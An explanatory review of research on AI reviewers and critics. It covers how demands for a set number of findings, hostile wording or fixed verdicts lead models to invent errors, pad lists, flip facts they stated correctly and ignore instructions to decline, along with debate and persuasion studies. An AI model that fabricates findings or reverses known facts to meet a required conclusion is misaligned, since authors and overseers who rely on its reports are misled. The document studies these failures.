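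The check on the findings was largely automated. GPT-5 Mini wrote descriptions of the true errors, the researchers inspected 15 of them, and GPT-OSS-120B decided whether each finding matched a description. The prompts differed in method as well as tone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of scepticism. A comparison of six critic wordings in data cleaning, discussed later, concerns what happens when another model acts on the criticism.

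### Assertions, stakes and explanations

Whether a request asserts an error can matter as much as its tone. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that review records of other AI agents' work. A remark that asserted a particular kind of failure changed their verdicts far more than one that asked them to check for it. "Find the error in this proof" may therefore be riskier than "check this proof for errors", because it states that an error exists. The result fits the argument by Shapira and colleagues that models treat assertions in a prompt as evidence.

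On four of the five datasets, a remark claiming the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a matching remark claiming it had succeeded. The remark had the most effect in the system prompt or in a final message from the user, and about half as much in the middle of the record.

Telling a reviewer that the stakes are high is an unreliable way to get a tougher review. In *Context Over Content* (2026), judges of 1,520 responses became more lenient when the prompt included a single sentence about the consequences of their verdict. Their written reasoning never mentioned that sentence. Shahriar and colleagues' warning about security breaches barely changed the hit rate.

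A request can also make a model readier to object without being hostile. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether programs met their specifications. When the prompt also asked GPT-4o to explain its answer, the number of faulty programs it accepted in one dataset fell from 19 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. The unfounded objections included misread specifications, unstated requirements and imagined crashes.

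*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication with six reviewers, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Asking for an explanation and a proposed fix raised the false rejection rate from 10.6% to 16.0%, while the false acceptance rate barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. A hostile prompt usually asks for detailed objections as well as a harsh tone, so some of its false alarms may come from the request for detail. Requiring a set number of findings adds further pressure to object.

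### Strictness inside the model

Researchers can also make a model more critical without changing the prompt, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern by planting arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the written reasoning of four models. The models often still reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. The researchers averaged the activations in these runs and subtracted the average for ordinary runs on the same questions. They call the difference a "critique vector".

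Phan and colleagues then asked the models to find errors in other solutions. On a set of mathematics problems called ProcessBench, adding the vector improved the models' accuracy in locating errors by about 5%, and subtracting it reduced their accuracy. In a few cases, notably with the small model Qwen3-4B, adding the vector also led the model to reject correct work. Phan and colleagues think it may push the model to revise reasoning that was already right. The loss of accuracy on correct work was small, and the score that combines accuracy on correct and flawed work still rose. The models may have become better at telling the two apart, or may just have struck a better balance between missed errors and false alarms.

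*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trade-off in a related experiment. The experiment compared a model's activations just before it correctly rejected a wrong step with those just before it wrongly accepted one. Adding the difference to the model's activations throughout a review made it stricter, so it tended to catch more errors but approve fewer correct solutions. Pushing the model towards leniency had the opposite effects.

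Zhou and colleagues improved on both counts only when they used the model's activations to estimate whether each solution was right and chose the direction of the push to match. A hostile instruction is more like the uniform push, because it applies to both sound and flawed work. However, neither experiment shows that hostile wording acts on the same activations.

Zhou and colleagues also read some of the failed reviews by one model, Qwen3-8B. Its written reasoning often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. When it wrongly accepted a step, it repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it wrongly rejected one, it treated a matter of style as a mathematical error. In one case, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of how the solution labelled the length and width.

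### Critics that are free to agree

The best evidence against expecting models to invent errors constantly comes from critics that were not told to be hostile. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed and argued its case, and a weaker model then judged the answer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids, so the researchers could check every answer.

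The critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases and objected to a right one in 0.8% to 10.7%. Every critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it objected to right ones, even though most of the answers were right and there were more chances to object wrongly. The table converts the published shares into the measures used here.

| Critic | Task | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
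|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Code | 47% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 5% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 16% | 67% |

All five critics have a positive c, so they objected only on strong evidence. Even without an instruction to attack, their criticism made the judge significantly more accurate in three of the five pairings of critic and judge, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers.

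The same figures also provide the best argument for a sterner instruction. GPT-OSS-120B missed more than half of the wrong answers, and its threshold was about 0.9. If firmer wording lowered the threshold to 0.5 without changing discrimination, the hit rate would rise from 47% to 62% and the false alarm rate from 4% to 10%, which many users would consider a good trade. Nobody has tested whether any wording has this effect, and stronger wording could easily lower the threshold too far.

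Even critics that were free to agree sometimes invented faults. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the correct solution to one puzzle, then misread a 6 in the proposed answer as a 7 and rejected it. It maintained its objection after the other model quoted the row. Qwen3.5-122B traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the other model pointed out the missing step, it repeated the same trace.

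In another case, the critic accepted a correct program, but the judge invented a fault. The judge claimed that a line of code would corrupt a list, although the line above prevents that. Its prompt had told it to construct its own counterexample, which is impossible for a correct program, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this instruction encouraged the invention.

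## What happens when a reviewer must report problems

A required number of findings can limit precision. If a work has two real flaws and the reviewer must report ten, at most two of the ten can be real, so precision cannot exceed 20%. If the reviewer catches only one of the flaws, precision drops to 10%. In general, if a work has F real flaws and the reviewer must report K separate findings, with K larger than F, precision is at most F/K, however capable the reviewer is.

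A reviewer who finds fewer serious problems than required can present trivial faults as serious, split one flaw into several findings or invent a problem. Splitting keeps every finding true, but the author learns nothing from the repeats.

A quota also overrides the reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem. With a quota of ten, the reviewer must report its ten strongest suspicions, even if the tenth is very weak, as it will be when the work is good.

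Repeated reviews further limit how many findings can be real. Suppose a program has six real flaws, each review must return five findings, and the author fixes every real flaw a review finds without adding new ones. If all five findings in the first review are real, only one in the second can be. If the second review finds that last flaw, none of the findings in the third can be real.

### A rule against approval

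A requirement to report problems doesn't have to specify how many. *Adversarial Review*, part of the documentation for the BMad software-building framework, tells the reviewer to assume that problems exist and find them. The reviewer may not answer "looks good". If it finds nothing, the process halts, and the reviewer must either analyse the work again or explain why it found nothing.

The rule therefore lets a reviewer approve sound work but makes it easier to report something, because one weak finding completes the review, while an empty list counts as a problem to resolve. A longer page of BMad's documentation comes closer to setting a quota. It gives three to eight real issues as the right range for any review, from a ten-line change to a new payment system. It treats repeated results of zero or one as a sign that the reviewer isn't thorough enough, and more than 20 as a sign of nitpicking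 or hallucination.

BMad's reasons for the rule are mostly about people. Human reviewers skim the work, notice nothing wrong and approve it. They defer to senior colleagues, and they have other things to do. Having to find problems makes them look for longer and ask what is missing as well as what is wrong. These reasons apply only partly to models, which have no other work waiting but have their own tendency to be lenient. BMad gives examples to support the rule but no measurements.

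BMad's documentation warns that "Because the AI is instructed to find problems, it will find problems," even where there are none. Users should expect nitpicks, misunderstandings and hallucinated concerns, and decide for themselves which findings are real. In two of the documentation's four sample false positives, the reviewer wrongly claims that a program lacks something. One reviewer reports that a program doesn't handle database errors, when another layer of the software does. Another complains that a function doesn't check the format of email addresses, which an earlier step has already checked.

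BMad also advises users to keep the reviewer independent by withholding design documents and the author's reasoning. This probably makes such mistakes more common, because a reviewer who sees less of the project is more likely to think something is missing when it is elsewhere.

The longer page ends with an example that BMad presents as a success. The reviewer lists eight findings about a few lines of code that create a user account. Several are serious if there is no other code, such as the lack of any check on user input. But the reviewer also claims that the code "Returns 200 even on failure", where 200 is the status a web server sends to report success. The program replies only after the database call has finished, and a failed call would normally raise an error first. The reviewer also reports, as a high-severity problem, that anyone can use the code without logging in. That is normal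 for a sign-up page, since new users have no account yet, and the corrected program, which BMad calls "production-ready", still has no login check. BMad doesn't mark either finding as doubtful, so even people who warn about false positives can miss some.

BMad's advice to review ordinary work once and critical code twice fits the arithmetic. By the third review, false positives and nitpicks increasingly dominate, and from the fourth onward the reviewer produces mostly noise.

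### A critic that kept blocking plans

A critic that can block work can do more damage than one that only comments. Four Signals' *I Told My LLM Critic to Be Adversarial* (2026) summarises the experience of Debashish Ghosal, who developed PlannerCritic, an open-source tool in which a language model reviews plans. When Ghosal told the model to be adversarial, it began to block plans for being "not thorough enough" instead of for concrete safety defects, and wrongly escalated 16 goals.

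A critic can call any plan "not thorough enough", since every plan could go into more detail. The objection may be true, but treating it as a reason to stop usually makes it an inflated finding.

Ghosal added explicit severity rules to the prompt and a check in ordinary program code. The check lets an objection block a plan only if it belongs to one of four categories: unsafe ordering of steps, weak provision for undoing them, unverified dependencies and infeasibility. It turns any other blocking objection into a warning. In 92 later runs, the critic raised 132 blocking objections, none of them merely advisory. According to Four Signals, all 132 concerned real structural defects.

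The absence of advisory objections is weak evidence that the critic's judgement improved, because the program now removes any objection the critic places outside the four categories. The critic could still file a vague objection about completeness under "infeasibility", so the claim that all 132 defects were real matters more. Four Signals doesn't explain who checked them or how. It also doesn't report a run with a neutral prompt, which would show how much of the original problem came from the word "adversarial".

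### What a stated number does to the count

The best measurements of the effect of specifying a number of errors come from grammar checking. Kun (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, introduced ErrorBench, a test that uses more than 120 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. An annotator had marked three to seven mistakes in each passage.

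Kun gave six models the same standing instruction to list every grammatical error they found, with a short description of each and a total. Kun then used five versions of the request. In one, Kun asked whether the text had any errors. In another, Kun told the model that the text contained errors and asked it to find them. In the other three, Kun told the model that the text contained exactly as many errors as the annotator had marked, two more than that, or two fewer. The table shows how many more or fewer errors each model reported, on average, than the annotator had marked.

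| Model | Asked whether there are errors | Told there are errors | Number two too low | Correct number | Number two too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.7 | +2.4 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.8 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 | +2.6 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
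| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 |

The two false numbers differ by four. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more findings when given the higher number than when given the lower one, so they nearly always reported as many as the prompt indicated. When the number was two too high, GPT-5.4 matched it exactly in every passage. The Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more findings with the higher number.

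Kun's prompts tell the model how many errors exist but do not order it to "find at least ten", so the experiment tests something close to a quota, but not an actual quota. The two probably have similar effects on a model trained to follow instructions, but nobody has compared them on this test.

### Whether the extra findings are real

Kun scored the answers in two ways. The count score depends only on how many errors the model reported, so a model that lists five false errors in a passage with five real ones gets a perfect score. The location score measures whether the words the model quotes overlap with the words the annotator marked. It includes both hits and false alarms, with more weight on precision. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

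| Model | Count score, no number given | Count score, correct number | Location score, no number given | Location score, two too low | Location score, correct number | Location score, two too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

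The correct number made every count score in the table nearly perfect. It raised the location score by at most 0.04 for three of the four models, but Sonnet's location score rose as much as its count score. In a second test, on 100 passages, the models also had to write out a corrected text, and Kun compared their corrections with those of two annotators. Sonnet's location score rose by only 0.02 in that test. Across all six models, the count score rose by 0.21 on average and the location score by 0.04.

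The last three columns matter more for hostile reviews. In all four models, the location score fell as the number of errors stated in the prompt rose. When the prompt stated a lower number, the models listed fewer errors, and a larger share of them were probably real. The findings they added to reach a higher number matched the annotator's less often.

A finding that the annotator did not mark may still be a real error. Annotators disagree about grammar, and in the second test, accepting either annotator's corrections raised the location scores by 0.12 to 0.16 on average. The main test also counted a finding as wrong if Kun's program could not locate it in the passage. This happened with 22% of findings, often because the model had quoted no words. The models were therefore wrong less often than the low scores suggest. Comparisons between prompts for the same model are more reliable, because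 most of these problems affect every prompt.

The second test also casts doubt on the Gemini models' apparent resistance to a stated number of errors. Stating the correct number hardly changed Gemini 3.1's count score in the main test, but raised it from 0.73 to 0.93 in the second. Gemini may follow a stated number under one answer format and ignore it under another. Kun also notes that the main test cannot distinguish resistance to the number from consistently reporting too few errors.

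### From one finding to six

One passage shows how a model reaches a number. A learner wrote about the effects of seeing other people's happy lives, and the annotator marked four mistakes. "No problem" should be "no problems". In "people think of theirselves lowly and may lead to depression", "theirselves" should be "themselves", "lowly" should be "badly", and "may lead" needs a subject.

When Kun asked GPT-4o whether the passage had errors, it reported only "theirselves". When Kun said that there were exactly six, it reported six:

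- It kept the correct finding about "theirselves".
- It objected to a space before a comma or full stop in four places.
- It objected to the use of "a" before "depression".

Kun treats all five additions as fabricated. The objection about "a" is certainly invented. The passage has no "a" before "depression", and if the objection was that one was missing, it was wrong about the grammar.

The four complaints about spacing are harder to judge. Kun prints the passage with ordinary punctuation, which would make them false. But GPT-4o quoted "this ," and "sympathy .", and another answer in the experiment includes the complaint "space before comma". The collection from which Kun took the passages stores each punctuation mark as a separate unit, so a program that joins the units with spaces will put one before every comma and full stop. The text sent to the models probably contained these spaces.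 If so, the complaints are true but are inflated findings, because they concern how the text was prepared, not the learner's grammar. Confirming this would require the exact text that Kun sent to the models.

Either way, GPT-4o was padding its list. If the spaces were there, the passage had six of them, all equally wrong, but GPT-4o listed only four, just enough to bring its total to six problems.

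Requiring six findings also didn't help GPT-4o find more of the real mistakes. It still found only one of the four, so its hit rate stayed at 25%, while its precision, measured against the annotator's list, fell from 100% to 17%. A better reviewer could have found all four and reached a precision of 67%, so the required number explains only part of the drop. The rest came from GPT-4o choosing easy complaints about spacing over harder ones about grammar.

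Telling a model that a passage has few errors can also make it leave out real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in a passage where the annotator had marked three. When Kun told it that there was exactly one, it reported only the faulty phrase "the their". Most of the objections it dropped were about punctuation, but one was about "get connected or falling apart", where the annotator had also marked a mistake.

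Kun chose these single examples to illustrate how the effect can appear in a passage. The averages show how far the totals move.

### A number can also reduce the findings

A reviewer may report more errors than it really finds even when the prompt doesn't ask for a specific number. Without a number, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 more errors than the annotator, or about 12 in a passage with five. When the prompt asked for two more errors than the annotator had found, this excess fell to two.

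Reporting fewer findings did little to improve GPT-5.4's accuracy. The correct number limited how many findings it reported, but the model still had to choose which ones to keep. Given that number, it dropped about seven findings per passage, yet its location score stayed at 0.20. The score should have risen if the model had dropped mainly false alarms. In the second test it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, so the model may have discarded slightly more bad findings than good ones.

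Whether a quota increases or reduces invented findings depends on how many problems the model would report without one. If asked for ten problems, a model that would have reported only a few is likely to pad its list, while one that would have listed 20 may give a shorter and perhaps slightly better list. Most users don't know which kind of model they have, because they have never seen its answer without the quota.

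### Claiming that errors exist

In Kun's experiment, telling the models that a text contained errors had little effect by itself. It changed the average number of findings by between −0.2 and +0.7, depending on the model. This seems to conflict with *Grounded but Not Immune*, in which remarks asserting a failure strongly affected the verdicts of AI judges. But Kun's models already had a standing instruction to list every error, and the claim added only that there were some. The claim was also true, because every passage contained at least three marked mistakes. The experiment therefore didn't test how the models respond when told that a flawless text contains errors.

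For anyone who uses hostile reviews, the most important gap in the experiment is that it doesn't measure what a model does when it is told a text has errors and the text has none. It measures how a number in the prompt distorts a review of flawed work.

A prompt can also imply a flaw without stating it. "How badly does the missing control group damage this study?" assumes that the study has no control group, while "Does this study have a control group?" asks directly whether it has one. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested a similar difference with Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts containing the same falsehood.

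One version of the prompt presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva's answers accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. The other versions supported the falsehood with an invented source, claimed that everyone agreed with it, stated it as a premise or put it in a leading question, and then asked for the truth. With these, the model gave a wrong answer for only one to four of the facts.

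The model seems to have represented the correct answer internally, although it did not write it. In all 18 cases, Davide and Collovà found that answer among the words that the model's internal activations most strongly favoured. A model acting as a reviewer might likewise accept that a paper has a flaw when the prompt presupposes it, even if it would have rejected the same claim if asked directly.

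The study is only suggestive, because it covers one 7-billion-parameter model and 25 facts of general knowledge. A reviewer's situation also differs, because it has the work in front of it and can check. Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical across the five versions, but their example of a presupposed falsehood asks about London's population, not about the capital of France. The model could answer that question without mentioning the mistake, so some of the 18 failures may reflect the changed question rather than the presupposition. In a real request the two usually occur together, since someone who asks how badly a flaw damages a work has not asked whether the flaw is there.

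## How models argue for a verdict fixed in advance

A prompt can settle the verdict as well as presuppose a flaw. If the prompt is "Explain why this paper must be rejected", the model only has to supply the reasons. If the paper is sound, the model has to refuse, exaggerate minor flaws or invent errors.

People also tend to interpret evidence in ways that support a conclusion they want to reach, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Applied to a model, the term describes the text it writes and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

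### From a verdict to an invented finding

Consider a made-up memo to a town council:

> (1) The council closed Mill Street to cars on Saturdays for three months. (2) The number of visitors rose from 2,000 to 2,600 a Saturday. (3) Nine of the 12 shops reported higher sales and three reported lower sales. (4) Complaints about parking rose from 10 to 25 a month. (5) The council should run the trial for another three months and compare sales with those on a nearby street.

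Someone tells a model to explain why the council must reject the proposal. A required conclusion can corrupt the review in five ways.

| Step | What the reviewer writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting evidence | "Three shops lost sales, and complaints about parking more than doubled." | Both statements are true, but the reviewer leaves out the nine shops that gained and the 600 extra visitors. |
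| Reading ambiguous evidence one way | "The complaints show that residents have turned against the closure." | The 25 complaints may come from 25 households or from one persistent driver. |
| Applying a stricter standard to one side | "The higher sales prove nothing, because the shopkeepers reported them." | Shopkeepers also reported the lower sales, which the reviewer accepted. |
| Taking an invalid step | "The trial had no comparison street, so the closure did not increase sales." | Without a comparison, nobody knows whether the closure increased sales. |
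| Stating something false | "Most of the shops lost sales." | Only three of the 12 did. |

Selecting evidence can inflate a finding, if the reviewer treats three shops' losses as decisive, but it does not invent one by itself, because everything the reviewer writes is true. The one-sided reading, the double standard and the invalid step are reasoning errors, while "most of the shops" is a fabricated fact.

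The double standard is easy to miss because the reader has to compare two of the reviewer's sentences to notice it. The complaint about the comparison street is the most misleading of the five. It starts from a real weakness, but the memo proposes to fix that weakness, so the weakness is a reason to accept the proposal.

The steps in the table become more drastic from top to bottom, but a model does not have to take them in that order. It can start with a false statement even when good objections are still available.

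### Advocacy and falsehood

A user who asks for the case against a proposal is asking the model to select evidence for that side, but not to make false statements. Defence lawyers also select their evidence, and everyone in the courtroom knows it.

Some experimental prompts assign a model a position to defend without asking it to invent evidence. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), one model must always argue "yes" to a legal question and another must always argue "no", but the prompts tell both not to fabricate facts. The prompts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) stress that a model defending an answer should not concede, and tell it to pick the best quotations from a story. The model therefore has to select its evidence, but the quotations should still be real.

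Double standards and invalid steps are harder to classify, because the user's plans for the review matter as much as the wording of the request. Someone preparing for a hostile interview may want to hear bad objections, since the interviewer may raise them, but they are of no use to someone revising a draft.

Even honest advocacy can mislead a reader who has not seen the prompt. A journal editor who receives a critical report normally assumes the reviewer read the paper before deciding to reject it.

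### Rejections written to order

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review*, tested how Claude 2.0, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, argues for a fixed verdict. They took 20 cancer papers from eLife, a journal that publishes reviewers' reports alongside papers, and gave the model the unmodified manuscripts that the human reviewers had seen. In separate sessions, the model wrote three recommendations to reject each paper. Two cancer researchers then rated how reasonable the recommendations were, from 1 to 5. One scored 76.7% of them above 3, and the other 58.3%.

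The experts rated reasonableness, not truth, so these figures don't show how many of the objections were real. Some probably were, since no paper is perfect, as Zhu and colleagues point out. But a fluent objection to something the authors never did could also have scored well. Length may also have raised the scores, since the rejections averaged 383 words, against 313 for the model's ordinary reviews, and longer responses tended to score higher.

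In another part of the experiment, the model wrote comments asking authors to cite particular articles, including some from materials science that had nothing to do with the cancer papers. A few of these irrelevant requests got a 5. A researcher then picked out requests that seemed reasonable, and the model wrote rebuttals to them. Both experts gave every rebuttal at least a 3. The model could argue acceptably both for and against a demand, so an editor who saw only one of the two arguments would learn little about whether the demand was justified.

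*Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024) asks a model to explain why an answer is correct, and repeats the question for every possible answer. The model can write a plausible justification even for a wrong answer, but this does less harm here because a later debate compares the justifications. A hostile review with a required conclusion contains only the argument for that conclusion.

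### Summaries written for one side

Selection is easier to measure when someone has already listed what a fair account should contain. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarise 200 judgments of Switzerland's highest court for different readers. The prompts told the model to act as a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or a lawyer for one side of a private dispute, or gave it no role.

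In a preliminary test, another model, o3-mini, compared o1's summaries with neutral ones that experts had written for a law blog. It gave each summary a bias score from 0 to 10 based on what it left out. Summaries for judges scored about 6.5. Summaries for prosecutors scored 0.15 higher, while those for the three kinds of advocate scored 0.48 to 0.57 higher.

These differences are small on a ten-point scale. Even the summaries for an impartial judge scored 6.5, so ordinary omissions seem to count as bias on this scale, and the gaps between roles are more informative than the scores. Lack of space does not explain the gaps, since o1's summaries in criminal cases averaged 670 words for defence lawyers and 380 for judges.

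The models had mostly done what the prompts asked. The prompt for defence lawyers asked for arguments and facts that helped the client, and for replies to likely counterarguments. The prompt for prosecutors told the model to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires of real prosecutors, and its summaries scored almost the same as the judges'. But Cho and colleagues found that summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the prompt asked for balance.

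The measurements concern omissions, the mildest of the five steps. They don't show whether the summaries for advocates contained more false statements.

### Debaters assigned to a side

A model may have to argue for a verdict that contradicts the one it would otherwise give. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its own view. They also reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145 of the original 300.

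The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They sometimes defended their own view and sometimes the opposite one, and were more persuasive when they defended their own. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the one against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

A well-written case for rejection therefore doesn't show that the model would have rejected the work if asked neutrally. However, AI judges made all these assessments, and nobody could count how many of the arguments were wrong because questions of opinion have no answer key.

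In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had human judges assess claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The adviser had reference sources and was supposed to cite them.

In 140 sessions, a human judge started with the right answer and the adviser, a model, was assigned to argue for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49.3% of them. In another 83 sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and 74.7% of those ended with the right answer. Judges' overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers argued opposite sides, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

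Part of a model's persuasiveness comes from how much it writes. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems changed people's political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite human debaters did. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A long list of objections may likewise convince an author by its length.

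### True facts and a false accusation

A model can follow a rule against inventing facts and still mislead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The prompts allowed both models to offer rival interpretations of the facts in the story, but not to fabricate anything or bring in outside evidence.

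Before the debates, the researchers generated two reasons to suspect each person in a story and two reasons to clear them, with two interpretations of the facts behind each reason. For example, an innocent suspect's presence near the scene can be read as an opportunity to commit the crime or as an ordinary errand. A model accusing that suspect can therefore build its case entirely from true facts by choosing which to mention and how to interpret them.

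The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. They made the speeches longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies or gave undue weight to an early piece of information. Across 369 participants, who each judged one debate, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar effects, but none of the effects was statistically significant by itself.

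The 8.6 points are probably not typical of ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The experiment measured the participants' verdicts, not how well the models obeyed the ban on invention. It still shows that checking a critic's facts is not enough without also asking what else those facts could mean and which facts are missing.

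Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be because physical evidence is a better guide than motive, or because more careful readers noticed it.

### When there is no case to argue

In most real disputes, each side has some valid argument to make. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, had models write the most convincing arguments they could for either party in legal disputes. But a hostile reviewer of sound work may have no valid criticism to make. The experiments closest to this situation come from law, where researchers can construct cases in which no valid argument exists.

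In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) assigned a model sides to argue in trade secret disputes. They described each case with a few items from a standard list of 26 facts, such as "the owner took security measures" or "the owner disclosed the information in public", each of which favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. The model had to argue for the plaintiff, then for the defendant, then for the plaintiff again, each time comparing the current case with an earlier one that shared some of its facts.

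The researchers made three kinds of case sets, with 90 sets of each kind. In the first, both sides had a suitable earlier case. In the second, the earlier case that shared a side's helpful fact was one that side had lost. In the third, the current case shared no relevant facts with either earlier case. The model should have declined to argue in the second and third kinds.

GPT-4.1 then listed the facts claimed in each argument so the researchers could compare them with the real ones. The table gives the number of false claims per 100 real facts. A false claim is a fact that appears in none of the cases or belongs to a different case.

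| Model | Suitable cases | Cases with the wrong outcome | No shared facts | No shared facts, with extra instructions | No shared facts, with separate checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 4.3 | 21.9 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 1.9 |

The models rarely invented facts when they had a real case to argue. When the earlier cases had gone against the side they were told to support, they almost never declined to argue, but they still invented little. They could cite genuine similarities to those cases, even though a case that the plaintiff lost is a poor reason for the plaintiff to win. False claims became much more common only when there were no similarities to cite. This suggests that models required to reach a given conclusion use real material when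 they have it and invent more when they have none.

For example, in an argument for the defendant, GPT-4o-mini claimed that in both the current case and an earlier one, the owner had disclosed the secrets to outsiders and had done so in a public forum. These facts were true only of the earlier case.

The extra instructions told the models to avoid inventing facts and to decline if they had no basis for an argument. The instructions helped GPT-4o-mini, but the other three models made more false claims with them than without. Even with these instructions, the models declined in at most 18% of the cases without shared facts, and GPT-4o never did.

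Separate checking worked better. A "factor analyst" model compared the argument with the facts and could stop the process, while another model improved the style. With this arrangement, the four models declined to argue in 13% to 88% of the cases without shared facts. These refusals probably account for some of the fall in false claims, since a model that declines to argue makes none.

GPT-4o did much better in a related experiment. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 30 sets of cases without shared facts. The prompt told the models to reply with a specific phrase and stop if they found no shared facts to support an argument. GPT-4o did so in 87% of the sets, Qwen-QWQ-32B in 57% and Llama 4 Maverick in 50%. Three of the other five models never did.

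The explicit rule and the ready-made phrase may explain why GPT-4o declined so much more often here than with Zhang and Ashley's instructions. The cases also contained more facts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. How often a model declines seems to depend heavily on the details of the task. The models in both experiments are considerably older than the best current ones.

When GPT-4o failed to stop, it usually stated the facts correctly. In one example, it made a reasoning error by arguing that two facts in the current case supported the plaintiff. The current case did contain both, but the earlier case did not, so the argument lacked the comparison it needed.

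### Reversing a fact that the model had right

A model can also contradict something it has just stated correctly when it is required to reach a given conclusion. An independent tester with a background in procurement reported examples on a public forum and called the pattern "goal-oriented factual inversion".

In one test, the tester posed as a chief executive under pressure from investors and asked for a board memo recommending a revised contract. Section 25 of the contract gave certain rights to the company. The tester says the model had understood this, but it wrote in the memo that the rights belonged to the company's client, which made the revision look better than it was. In another test, a model warned that a patient should not combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with the painkiller naproxen. When the tester then asked for clinical paperwork, the model wrote a formal justification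 of the prescription.

The evidence is thin. The tester tried four models in two languages, invented all the scenarios, and documented examples in two fields. The report doesn't give the number of attempts or compare the results with those from a neutral request, so it can't show how often models argue for a verdict fixed in advance or what causes them to do so.

The tester argues that this is a new kind of failure, separate from hallucination and sycophancy. The contract memo doesn't need a new category, since it contains a fabricated fact that supports a required conclusion. But the two-step procedure is useful, because a model that states a fact correctly and then reverses it is unlikely to be ignorant of it. The tester missed the contract error at first, despite more than 22 years of experience in the field.

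### Why models comply

The simplest explanation is that the model wrote a rejection because the user asked for one. On this view, the model could still give an accurate verdict if the user asked for that instead. The summaries for Swiss prosecutors fit this explanation, since the model wrote more balanced ones when the prompt asked for them. Obedience explains the failures to decline less well, because the models had instructions to stop. However, a model told both to argue and to stop may follow the wrong instruction.

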